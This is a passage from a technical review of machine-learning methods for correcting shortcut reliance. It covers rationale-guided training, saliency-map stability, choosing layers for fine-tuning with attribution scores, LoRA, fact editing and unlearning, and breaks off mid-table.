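| Shuffled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

GradMask takes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores and penalises it at pixels outside the rationale. "Shuffled surroundings" means training on images whose pixels outside the rationale were put in random order. ActDiff gives the network both the full image and a shuffled copy, and penalises differences between the internal activations they produce.

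On pneumonia, GradMask had the best maps but did no better than guessing. ActDiff had the best AUC, although its maps overlapped less with the rationales than the uncorrected model's did. An engineer who chose by the maps would therefore have picked GradMask instead of ActDiff. Across their training runs on the X-rays, Viviano and colleagues found no relationship between good maps and good generalisation, although they had expected one and did find one on an artificial dataset of crosses and squares.

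Part of the reason may be that a cue isn't always confined to one part of the image. The hospital and camera position can affect contrast or the apparent shape of the body, which are visible both inside and outside the lungs. A map that highlights only the lungs can't show whether the model uses signs of disease or the contrast. The rationale for the heart task was also just a circle that excluded the image's edges, so overlap with it is a rough measure of whether the model used the heart.

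Correction can also harm a model that has no shortcut to correct. With balanced training data, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 on the heart task and from 0.76 to 0.60 on pneumonia. This is another reason to confirm the shortcut with an edit before retraining.

### When rationales do help

Rationales may still be useful despite these results. Ying and colleagues repeated the random-rationale control for their own method, VisFIS, on three sets of questions about images. The test questions had a different mix of answers from the training questions.

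| Training | Artificial scenes | Photographs (GQA) | Photographs (VQA-HAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Random parts of the image hidden | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| VisFIS with random rationales | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |
| VisFIS with real rationales | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |

Here, real rationales helped whereas random ones did harm, so the gains can't come merely from disrupting training. The improvement was largest on the artificial scenes, where the rationales are exact. The alignment objective alone raised accuracy there by 4.8 points, so penalising a map can sometimes improve the model's behaviour as well as the map. Dembinsky and colleagues got much less from the same kind of objective, which suggests its value depends on the task.

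On the artificial scenes, the most accurate model's maps had a correlation of 0.23 with the rationales, compared with 0.29 for the model trained without rationales. Ying and colleagues also found that among individual answers with faithful maps, those with more plausible maps were more often correct, with estimated accuracy rising from about 12.5% to about 90% as plausibility increased. When a map was unfaithful, plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy.

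Bad rationales may account for some of the earlier failures. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) examined a common way of matching human annotations to the objects a model receives, which counts any object that overlaps the marked area as relevant. This gave an average of 5.4 relevant objects per question, while matching by meaning gave 2.6, so more than half of the objects counted were irrelevant. Some questions also lacked the visual information needed for an answer, so no method could have based its answer on the right evidence.

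Together, the studies support guidance when the rationale contains the evidence that determines the answer and the cue lies outside it. Even then, using the rationale to change the training images is better than only penalising the map. The penalty alone makes more sense when the engineer can't edit the cue out, but checking the result is then more important.

### Maps that shift while the answers stay right

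Maps can also change during ordinary fine-tuning, without any explanation loss. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, first with the pretrained layers frozen and then with layers unfrozen. The AUC rose from about 0.97 to above 0.99. They compared maps from the two stages on 2,430 images that all three networks had classified correctly both times, so no change in a map could come from a corrected mistake.

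The table gives the overlap between the earlier and later highlights, where 1 would mean no change. Both map methods are relatives of Grad-CAM.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |

All the maps shifted, and which network looked most stable depended on the map method. For COVID-19 images in InceptionV3, the overlap was 0.720 with one method and 0.404 with the other. The networks' weights changed between the two stages, so some of the shift may come from the networks using different evidence. But the overlaps can't distinguish a change in what a network uses from a change in how a map method responds to the network. Elangovan and Ting argue that anyone claiming explanations are stable should name the map method or test several.

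A different map does not prove that a corrected model has a different decision rule. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about moving a model between hospitals. The maps shifted, but the direction of the shift depended on the disease and the type of network, so a shift alone did not show whether decisions had become less reliable. In text, *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) interprets continued changes in word maps late in fine-tuning as a possible sign of growing reliance on shortcuts. Such changes are a good reason to test the model on edited text, which could confirm or rule out that reliance.

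A map can also stay stable while the model changes. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) studied methods that adjust a model to new tissue images after training. Several of them kept the maps much the same while the model's confidence became a worse guide to its accuracy. People can make maps misleading on purpose by altering a model or its inputs so that the explanation looks acceptable but the model's behaviour hardly changes.

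### A verification list

Clean test data can miss a shortcut that survives a correction. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, trained a network on chest X-rays with watermarks that usually matched the diagnosis, then fine-tuned it on X-rays without watermarks. On clean test images its AUC was 0.814, not far below the 0.867 of a network that had never seen the watermarks. When they put each watermark only on X-rays of patients without the matching disease, the AUC fell to 0.012. The network still followed the watermark almost perfectly, because fine-tuning on clean images had not penalised it for doing so.

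The engineer should compare the corrected model with the original on each of these checks, and repeat the training with several random seeds:

1. Test on data where the cue is absent, where it is random, and where it points to the wrong class. Use separate images with the same kinds of shift to choose the strength of the correction. Some loss of accuracy on data that still contain the helpful cue is acceptable.
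2. Run the model on the cue alone and on the evidence alone. Accuracy on the cue alone should fall towards chance, while accuracy on the evidence alone should hold up. For questions about images, *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) combines the two checks. An answer passes if it stays the same when the model receives only the relevant objects, and changes when it receives only the irrelevant ones. Use a filler that did not appear in the correction's training images.
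3. Compute maps with a method that training did not use, preferably from another family. Occlusion is a good choice after a gradient penalty. If only the penalised map has improved, the model has probably met the penalty without giving up the cue.
4. Hold back some explanations. Keep the rationales for a set of examples out of training, and don't look at one of the map methods until every setting is final. A map that the engineer uses to choose between models becomes a target as well, even if it never appears in the loss.
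5. Repeat the correction with random or reversed rationales. If these help as much as the real ones, the improvement comes from something else in the training.

The test on shifted data should carry the most weight. Ying and colleagues compared many models on the artificial scenes and found that accuracy on the shifted questions had a correlation of only 0.33 with accuracy on the relevant objects alone, compared with 0.86 for ordinary test accuracy. Their shift was in the mix of answers, so cue-only inputs may be more informative about a specific watermark, but they can't replace a test on complete images. If the maps improve but accuracy on the shifted data does not, the engineer should treat the correction as a failure and change the training data or retrain different layers.

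## Choosing which layers, heads or weights to fine-tune

A correction can fail because it changed the wrong layers. Retraining only the last layer can't recover information that earlier layers have discarded, and retraining every layer on a few hundred images can damage abilities the model still needs. Component attribution is one way to choose which layers, heads or weights to update.

### From inputs to components

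Component attribution can work much like occlusion. To score a component, such as an attention head, the engineer replaces its activation (the numbers it passes on) with the activation it produces for a different input, then runs the rest of the network as usual. Arora and colleagues point out that this takes a separate forward pass for every component. A gradient can estimate all the effects in one backward pass:

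score = (a − a′) × ∂S/∂a

Here a is the component's activation on the original input, a′ is its activation on the comparison input, and S is the output to explain. Suppose a head outputs 3 for a photograph and 1 for a scrambled copy, and raising its output by 1 raises the class score by 0.5. The head's attribution score is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1.

This is gradient times input applied inside the network. It has the same weakness with effects that have levelled off, and integrated gradients again reduces it. Arora and colleagues instead learn a mask that sets how much of its original activation each component keeps. They train the mask to preserve the model's output while randomly varying the limit on how many components may keep their activations. A single run therefore ranks the components for every possible limit.

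The components chosen for fine-tuning have to suit a whole task, so the engineer averages the scores over many examples. A high average means that the current model relies on a component, but not necessarily that the component is one of the best to retrain.

### Why change only part of a network

The main reason to fine-tune only part of a model is to limit forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning. In *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Kialy and Ben-Artzi (2026) started with a vision transformer that classified 80.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Fine-tuning all its weights on one of three small tasks lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 49.5 percentage points on average.

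Fine-tuning every weight can also reduce accuracy on the new task when examples are scarce. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) added noise to the weights in one block of layers of a trained network, then tried to repair the network by fine-tuning. When the noise was in the first block, fine-tuning that block alone restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for fine-tuning every weight and 33.7% for fine-tuning only the last layer. When the noise was in the third block, fine-tuning every weight did as well as fine-tuning that block alone.

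Fine-tuning only a small part of the model also limits side effects, because the engineer knows which parts changed and can restore the old weights if something else breaks.

Freezing weights saves less computation than the number of frozen weights suggests. Training still has to run the whole network forwards and carry gradients back through frozen layers to reach any trainable ones below them. Kialy and Ben-Artzi timed seven methods that trained between 0.1% and 100% of the weights. An epoch (one pass through the training data) took 0.74 to 1.69 times as long as with full fine-tuning. One method trained only 0.3% of the weights but saved no time, because it computed gradients for all the weights and then discarded most of those gradients.

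### LoRA, the usual alternative

Most teams that want a cheaper form of fine-tuning use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for language models. LoRA freezes each original table of weights W₀ and adds the product of two thin tables, which are the only parts it trains:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, it contains a million weights. With a rank of 4, B is 1,000 × 4 and A is 4 × 1,000, so training adjusts only 8,000 numbers. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, the engineer can add BA to W₀, so the model runs as fast as before.

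LoRA restricts each weight update to a low-rank product BA, but that product can still change every entry of W₀, and the standard recipe adds one to every layer. An engineer can combine LoRA with component attribution by adding LoRA only to the layers that attribution selects.

LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, but the difference depends on the task. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), models trained on programming instructions scored 0.509 on retained abilities with LoRA and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.567 and 0.559. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found an advantage for LoRA even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, but at high learning rates LoRA could forget more. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) still found a substantial loss with ordinary LoRA, but recovered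 about 4 percentage points by penalising changes that the original model was sensitive to.

### Surgical fine-tuning

Before 2022, engineers who froze part of a network usually kept the early layers fixed and retrained the last few. Lee and colleagues showed that the best place depends on how the new data differ from the old. They retrained one block at a time on a small set of new examples and chose the best block with separate validation data. The table gives accuracy on the new kind of data:

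| What changed | Dataset | Best part to retrain | Best part alone | All weights | Relative gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images became noisy or blurred | CIFAR-C | First block | 82.8% | 79.9% | 81.4% |
| Classes contained new subtypes | Entity-30 | Middle block | 81.2% | 79.3% | 80.6% |
| Labels were renumbered | CIFAR-Flip | Last layer | 93.8% | 85.9% | 87.7% |
| Background stopped predicting the bird | Waterbirds | Last layer | 89.9% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
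| Sex stopped predicting hair colour | CelebA | Last layer | 86.2% | 82.2% | 82.2% |

Their explanation is that each kind of shift leaves most of the network's computation valid. If blur changes the pixels but not the objects, the first layers can learn to compensate and the later ones can stay as they are. If the labels are renumbered, the features are still correct and only the last layer needs to change. The results for Waterbirds and CelebA agree with the success of last-layer retraining in reducing models' reliance on shortcuts.

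In tests of a vision transformer on two real datasets, retraining only the layer that first processes the image patches worked best for tissue images from a new hospital (95.6%, against 92.3% for retraining all weights). For satellite images from other years and regions, retraining the last three layers worked best (44.9% against 38.9%). The kind of shift in a dataset is easier to identify once the result is known, so these findings can guide what to try first but don't establish a rule. On CIFAR-C, the advantage over retraining all weights shrank as the number of new examples grew.

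Trying every block requires one training run per block. The last column of the table shows a method that needs only one run. It divides the size of each weight tensor's gradient by the size of its weights, and gives tensors with a higher ratio a higher learning rate. Across seven datasets, this never did worse than retraining everything. But on Waterbirds and CelebA, the two datasets with shortcuts, it only matched retraining everything, although a better choice existed. Trying the blocks one by one is therefore worth the extra runs when the goal is to correct a shortcut.

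### Scores for layers and weights

Researchers have since proposed many other scores. In the table, g is the gradient of the training loss, θ stands for the weights, and h is a token's vector.

| Signal | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | ‖g‖ | Labels and a backward pass |
| Relative gradient norm | ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖ | Labels and a backward pass |
| Fisher information | Average of g² over the examples | Labels and a backward pass for each example |
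| Activation attribution | (a − a′) × average of ∂S/∂a | Pairs of inputs and several backward passes |
| LRP on weights | Half of the relevance that passes through the weight | A backward pass with special rules |
| Input–output similarity | Cosine of the angle between h before and after the layer | A forward pass only |

**Gradient norms** are the simplest basis for choosing layers. *Aletheia* (Saket, 2026) adds up each layer's gradient norm over five batches and attaches LoRA to the half of the layers with the highest totals. Training was 15% to 28% faster than with LoRA on every layer, but any half would have saved about as much time, and Saket did not compare the choice with a random half. *Efficient Layer-wise LLM Fine-tuning for Revision Intention Prediction* (Liu and Litman, 2025) lets the number of layers vary. It splits the layers into a high-norm and a low-norm group to minimize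 the sum of the two groups' variances, and fine-tunes the high group. Norms of 9, 8, 2 and 1 would split between 8 and 2, since each pair then has a variance of 0.25. The split is repeated during training, so a layer can leave the high group and return later.

**Fisher information** also identifies weights whose gradients have opposite signs on different examples. If a weight's gradient is 1 on one example and −1 on another, the average gradient is 0 but the average squared gradient is 1. Some methods select weights with high values on the new task, since changing them could change the model's answers there, while others protect weights with high values on an old task, since changing them could damage performance on it. *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models* (2025) warns that high scores early in training may reflect temporary noise. *Fisher-Guided Progressive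 Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracks how the scores change and gradually freezes groups of weights.

*GD-FPS* (2025) scores individual weights without a backward pass, multiplying the size of each weight by the average size of the activation it receives. *TR-PTS* (2025) uses Fisher information to set how many weights to train in each layer, with at least one per neuron.

These scores measure different things. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, compared two meanings of "important". A layer's necessity is the rise in the loss when the model skips it, and its plasticity is the size of the change that LoRA makes to it. In every ordinary transformer they tested with up to 14 billion weights, the two rankings ran in opposite directions, with the early layers most necessary and the late layers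 changing most. Gradient-based scores mostly agreed with necessity, and the size of the activations agreed with plasticity. In two larger transformers, necessity and plasticity were almost unrelated. In Mamba-style models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention, the two rankings overlapped.

The difference affects forgetting. Abbes and colleagues trained the same six layers on one task and then on another. Transformers forgot more of the first task when these were the six layers with the highest plasticity than when they were the six with the lowest. In Mamba-style models, the choice made no significant difference. An engineer who reads that a layer is "important" should therefore check how the authors measured importance before deciding whether to train or freeze it.

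### Input–output similarity

In *Where to Adapt Matters*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for a substitute for Fisher information that takes less compute. They measure how much each layer changes the direction of the vector at the last token of the prompt. If a layer changes (1, 0) to (1, 1), the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.71; if it changes (1, 0) to (1, 0.2), the similarity is 0.98. Their method attaches LoRA only to layers with an average similarity below 0.85, so it would train the first of these layers and skip the second. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) had already selected layers in a similar way, using a different measure of similarity.

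The calculation needs no correct answers, and 100 prompts took 2.8 seconds on Llama-3.2-3B. Across four models and two tasks, the rank correlation between similarity and Fisher information was between −0.76 and −0.91, so the layers that turn the vector most are usually the sensitive ones. Pang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions,

Fisher score ≥ A × (1 − similarity)

for some positive A. But A can differ from layer to layer, so the theorem does not guarantee the ranking. The measured correlations are the better evidence.

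They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics and tested how well the models still answered commonsense questions. The random sets had the same number of layers as the selected sets.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA on all layers | LoRA on random layers | LoRA on selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 25.8% | 27.1% | 31.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.1% | 43.8% | 56.7% | 58.1% |
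| Llama-3-8B | 32.0% | 25.4% | 29.1% | 34.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.4% | 37.0% | 38.5% | 46.2% |

On Llama-3.2-3B, selected layers kept 14.3 points more than LoRA on all layers, but random layers kept 12.9 of those points, so nearly all the benefit came from training fewer layers. On Mistral-7B, random layers accounted for only 1.5 of the 9.2 points, so the choice of layers clearly mattered there. In mathematics, the selected layers beat the random ones by only 0.5 to 1.6 points, and the tables don't show how much the results vary between random sets.

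The commonsense test is also a rough measure of forgetting. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-weight Llama model scored far below the 3-billion-weight one. Training the larger model on programming with ordinary LoRA raised its score from 32.0% to 61.7%. That gain is hard to explain as retained knowledge, so the original model probably failed many questions for reasons other than missing knowledge, such as the format of its answers.

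### Circuit Fine-Tuning

Kialy and Ben-Artzi score components by activation attribution before training begins. They call the selected set an adaptation circuit, after the term for a small sub-network that carries out a task. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, their method works like this:

1. **List the components.** Each of the 12 layers has 12 attention heads and one MLP block, which processes each token separately. That makes 156 candidates.
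2. **Corrupt the images.** Take 32 training images that cover the classes, and make a copy x′ of each image x with its 16 × 16 pixel patches in random order.
3. **Attach an untrained probe.** This is a final layer with tiny random weights. The output F is the log-probability it gives the correct class minus that of the other classes.
4. **Score each component.** Multiply the change in its activation between x and x′ by the average gradient of F at 12 points between them, as integrated gradients would.
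5. **Average and normalise.** Average the absolute scores over the 32 images, then divide by the component's number of weights. An MLP block has about 4.7 million weights and a head about 0.2 million, so a block with a score of 10 gets 2.1 per million weights and a head with a score of 1 gets 5.
6. **Fill the budget.** Take the best head in each layer, then add the next best components until the set contains the chosen share of the weights, which was 8% to 19% depending on the task.
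7. **Fine-tune.** Replace the probe with a new final layer, and train that layer and the selected components.

Scoring takes 5.2 seconds, about as long as 1.8 epochs of training on the small tasks in the main test. The scores identify components that respond strongly to the arrangement of the image and whose response affects the output. Because the probe uses no information about the classes, the scores cannot identify which components process the right evidence. To look for components that process a watermark, an engineer could use the same photograph with and without the watermark as x and x′, and the trained classifier's score as F, though Kialy and Ben-Artzi did not test this use.

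The main test used VTAB-1k, a set of 19 image tasks with 1,000 training images each. SPT and GPS are older methods that use gradients to choose which individual weights to fine-tune.

| Method | Weights trained | Average accuracy | Best epoch | Minutes to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 63.6% | 48.4 | 3.0 |
| LoRA | 0.4% | 69.9% | 35.2 | 1.6 |
| GPS | 0.3% | 73.3% | 64.7 | 4.2 |
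| SPT | 1.2% | 73.7% | 71.6 | 4.7 |
| Circuit Fine-Tuning | About 17% | 73.6% | 23.9 | 1.2 |

Circuit Fine-Tuning matched the accuracy of SPT, the most accurate of six baselines, in about 24 epochs, while the baselines needed 35 to 72. This comparison overstates its speed advantage because its training schedule ended at 35 epochs, so its best epoch could not come later. The baselines followed their published schedules of 100 epochs.

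A fairer test on six of the tasks gave every method the same number of epochs and retuned the baselines' learning rates. Circuit Fine-Tuning still came first, but by only 0.7 to 1.0 points. After 10 epochs it reached 74.7%, compared with 74.0% for full fine-tuning. Circuit Fine-Tuning led SPT, GPS and LoRA by 1.5 to 4.1 points when they trained about as many weights as it did. The method probably saves training time, though much less than the main table suggests.

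It also preserved the original model's ImageNet accuracy fairly well, with an average drop of 3.3 points, compared with 5.6 for LoRA and 49.5 for full fine-tuning. GPS, which changes far fewer weights, lost only 1.4 points.

The strongest evidence for the selection itself comes from a comparison with random components. On part of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the selected components reached 90.4%, while random components with the same number of weights reached 79.8%. Larger initial weights in the probe lowered the selected components' result to 86.1%. Kialy and Ben-Artzi also compared a selected 5% of a network with the remaining 95% on bird photographs. After five epochs, the 5% reached 79.1% and the 95% reached 77.4%. This is weak evidence for the choice of components, because the two sets differ so much in size that a random 5% might also have beaten the rest.

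The chosen set depends heavily on the probe's random weights. Two probes with different weights led to sets with a Jaccard overlap of 0.26 to 0.38, where chance would give 0.10 to 0.16. This overlap is the number of components the sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so two sets of 20 components that share 10 have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. Yet averaging the scores from up to ten probes changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Many different sets seem to work about equally well, and Kialy and Ben-Artzi rightly decline to interpret individual components.

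### Protecting the weights that earlier tasks use

Attribution can also show which weights to leave unchanged. In *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) train a language model on a series of tasks and use LRP to find the weights that earlier tasks depend on.

Their version also treats each weight as an input, and uses AttnLRP's half-and-half rule to split relevance equally between the weight and the activation it multiplies. In the earlier LRP example, a neuron with relevance 3 passed 2 and 1 to the two neurons below it. In this version, the two weights receive 1 and 0.5, and the two neurons below receive the same amounts.

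For each task, Liu and colleagues first fine-tune a separate copy of the model and compute these scores on examples it answers correctly. They rescale the scores to at most 1 and, for each weight, average the highest ones. When the model later learns a new task, R is the weight's highest score on any earlier task, with negative values set to zero. The update rule is

new gradient = (1 − R) × gradient

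If a weight scored 0.2 on one earlier task and 0.9 on another, R is 0.9, and a gradient of 0.5 shrinks to 0.05. A weight that no earlier task used keeps its full gradient.

The rule works as intended with plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a factor applied to the gradient largely cancels out if it stays the same throughout a task. With Adam, an engineer should instead multiply the finished step by (1 − R).

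The table gives average scores over the tasks in each series. Concept-1K has ten tasks that test knowledge of concepts, and the TRACE series has seven varied tasks, such as summarising meetings and completing code.

| Method | Concept-1K, Llama-3.2-3B | Concept-1K, GPT-2 | TRACE, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 13.75 | 5.87 | 36.45 |
| Freeze the lower layers | 13.37 | 6.17 | 33.05 |
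| Replay examples from old tasks | 13.58 | 7.57 | 33.36 |
| EWC, a penalty based on Fisher information | 13.33 | 0.10 | 22.68 |
| LRP scores | 16.35 | 7.92 | 41.99 |

On TRACE, the method raised the score on the first task from 43.2 without protection to 57.7, but raised the score on the last task by only 0.3 points. Less forgetting would produce this pattern, because the model has had no chance to forget the last task. On Concept-1K, Llama also gained 1.7 points on the last task, so part of that improvement has another cause. Liu and colleagues report the best result on nine of ten tasks with GPT-2, but in their table the method is best on six, including a tie.

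The baselines look weak. With EWC, GPT-2 scored near zero even on the task it had just learned, which suggests a badly chosen penalty strength more than a flaw in Fisher information. Liu and colleagues also did not try assigning the same values of R at random. That test would show how much the LRP calculation adds, because any rule that slows updates to many weights will reduce forgetting to some extent.

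### A procedure with controls

The controls matter more than the choice of signal, because training fewer weights can help by itself. The numbers below are practical suggestions.

1. **Try the simple options.** Retrain the last layer, then each large block in turn, then all layers with LoRA. Judge them on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label, and on a test of the abilities the model should keep.
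2. **Score the components on suitable data.** Use examples in which the shortcut and the label are separate, since otherwise a high score may simply mark the parts that process the shortcut. Include one cheap signal, such as the relative gradient norm.
3. **Check the scores.** Repeat them with new examples, and with new probes if the method uses them, and compare the overlap with chance. Also check that the scores separate the components. When *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) ranked a robot model's attention heads by how well each could classify, even the worst 20 reached 81.25%, so the ranking was of little use for selection.
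4. **Build the control sets.** Draw at least five random sets with the same number of trainable weights as the selected set. Match the number of heads and MLP blocks too, and apply any rule about covering every layer. Then draw sets of the same size from the complement, meaning the components that the method did not select. If the selected set contains 15% of the weights, the complement control should also contain 15%, not the remaining 85%.
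5. **Match the budget when comparing with LoRA.** *Targeted Adaptation of World-Action Models via Interaction and Motion Heads* (2026) trained 72 attention heads in a robot model, with 113.3 million trainable numbers, and set LoRA's rank to 77 to give it 113.5 million. But LoRA was attached to all the heads, so this comparison changes the method as well as the location. Random heads trained in the same way would isolate the location.
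6. **Train every set alike.** Use the same data and number of steps, tune the learning rate separately for each kind of set, and repeat with several seeds.
7. **Compare the results.** Keep the selected set only if it beats the whole range of random sets on the shifted data without forgetting more. If it beats the complement but not the random sets, the method may have identified parts to avoid without finding the best parts to train. If all three perform alike, choose whichever set is simplest to train and maintain.

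## Testing whether the highest-scoring parts are the best ones to change

A component can score highly because the model relies on it and still be a poor one to change. Suppose a model computes y = a·b·x, with weights a = 10 and b = 0.1. When the input x is 1, y is 1. An engineer wants to raise y with one gradient step on a weight at a learning rate of 0.001, which adds 0.001 times that weight's gradient to it.

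| Weight | Gradient | Weight × gradient | y without the weight | Rise in y after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.00001 |
| b = 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Suppose a model computes y = ab, with a = 10 and b = 0.1. Weight times gradient gives both weights a score of 1, and setting either to zero takes y to 0, so the model relies on them equally. But a small step of plain gradient ascent raises y about 10,000 times as much through b as through a. With Adam, the ratio is about 100, because its first step moves every weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. At a learning rate of 0.001, that step would raise y by about 0.01 through b and 0.0001 through a.

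The part of a network where a behaviour is found may not be the easiest part to change. For example, retraining only the last layer can stop a network from using a cue that its earlier layers still detect.

### Causal tracing and fact editing

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether finding a fact in a language model helps to change it. They located facts with causal tracing, an existing method that damages the input and then checks which activations repair the answer:

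1. **Run** the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. In their example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923.
2. **Damage** the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
3. **Restore** part of the calculation by running the damaged prompt again with the saved activations of a few neighbouring MLP layers at one token.
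4. **Score** those layers by the share of the lost probability that returns.

tracing effect = (p restored − p damaged) / (p original − p damaged)

If restoring some layers brought the probability of "Seattle" back to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.461/0.922, or 0.5.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They then used ROME, an editing method that computes a change to a single MLP layer, to replace each fact with a false one. They repeated the edit at nine layers and measured how much of the possible rise in the false answer's probability each edit achieved.

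Tracing effects were a poor guide to which layers to edit. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

This result is partly a ceiling effect, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or five, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, so there was much more room for tracing to help, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained.

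Tracing helped most in a variant called fact forcing, which trains the model to give the correct answer to the damaged prompt. With fine-tuning, tracing explained about 3% more of the variance, a small but statistically significant gain. Fact forcing has little practical use, but it starts from the same damaged input as tracing and also aims to raise the correct answer's probability. Tracing results were therefore slightly more informative when the change to the model resembled the tracing test.

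Residual connections may explain why edits work in layers that tracing does not single out. Suppose three layers add 1, 4 and 1 to the score of the correct answer. Tracing would single out the middle layer, but an edit that makes any of the three add 7 to a rival answer's score would change the output. Hase and colleagues propose that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". They did not test this explanation, and they find it puzzling because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones.

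Tracing may still help to set a general default for where to edit, even though it did not show where to edit a particular fact. ROME's designers used tracing averages over many facts to choose layer 6, which works well. ROME also does better when it targets the last token of the subject, a position that tracing had picked out. The experiments covered only short factual statements in two older models.

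### Unlearning with known locations

Unlearning is fine-tuning that removes particular knowledge, such as a person's phone number, while preserving everything else. Many methods locate the weights that seem to hold the knowledge and then change only those. Checking whether they found the right weights is hard, because comparing two attribution methods only measures whether they agree.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by deciding in advance where a model would store its facts. The researchers took the personal details of 1,200 fictional people from an existing dataset and split the people into six groups. During training, text about each group could change only that group's random 5% of the eligible weights, while ordinary text could change any weight. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights this way.

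Existing unlearning methods stopped the models from giving the details, but they were imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could recover the details. When Boglioni and colleagues supplied the true locations, even a simple gradient method erased the details thoroughly and resisted those attacks. This is the best evidence that location matters, but it comes from models trained to confine the facts to known weights, which ordinary training does not do.

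Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, also planted facts, but asked which weights were best to change. They stored invented facts in the language model Qwen2.5-7B by two routes, its original weights and added LoRA weights. Their storage score identified the route almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.981. They then unlearned 36 facts by each route, training about 6 million weights each time. The route that had stored the fact worked better for removing it in only 17 of the 36 cases, about what chance would give, while LoRA worked better in 35.

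The two counts are not independent evidence, because if half the facts were in each place, LoRA's near-universal success would by itself put the agreement close to 18. The experiment shows that a large difference between two ways of training can outweigh accurate knowledge of where a fact is, but not how useful that knowledge would be for choosing among similar weights, such as the columns of one layer.

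### Scoring the update instead of the storage

Qian and colleagues propose an alternative, the Intervention Score, which estimates what the planned update would do. For each group of weights, they take the direction in which the unlearning objective would push the group, and multiply it by the gradients of several test losses. This predicts how a small step would affect each loss:

score = (F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε)

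F is the predicted forgetting. R is the predicted damage to knowledge the model should retain, and P is the predicted damage to other protected behaviour. N is the predicted change on neutral text, which indicates a broad disturbance, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In this example, ε is small enough to ignore:

| Group | F | R | P | N | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
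| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Group 1 has the larger effect on the unwanted knowledge, but group 2 is the better choice because changing it does much less damage. The same principle scores the two weights from the start of the section by their squared gradients, which are 0.01 for a and 100 for b, whereas weight times gradient gives both the same score.

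The score is still an approximation. It describes a small step from the starting weights, while training may take hundreds of steps, and it leaves out the rescaling that an optimiser such as Adam applies.

Qian and colleagues compared ten other ways of choosing weights on two collections of facts, LACUNA and Natural-TOFU, the second of which they derived from an existing unlearning benchmark. They used two unlearning objectives, NPO and SimNPO. NPO makes unwanted answers less likely than they were in the original model, and SimNPO is a simpler version that doesn't compare against the original model. The table shows where five of the ten ranked on forgetting minus damage, with 1 as the best.

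| Basis for choosing | Natural-TOFU, NPO | Natural-TOFU, SimNPO | LACUNA, NPO | LACUNA, SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
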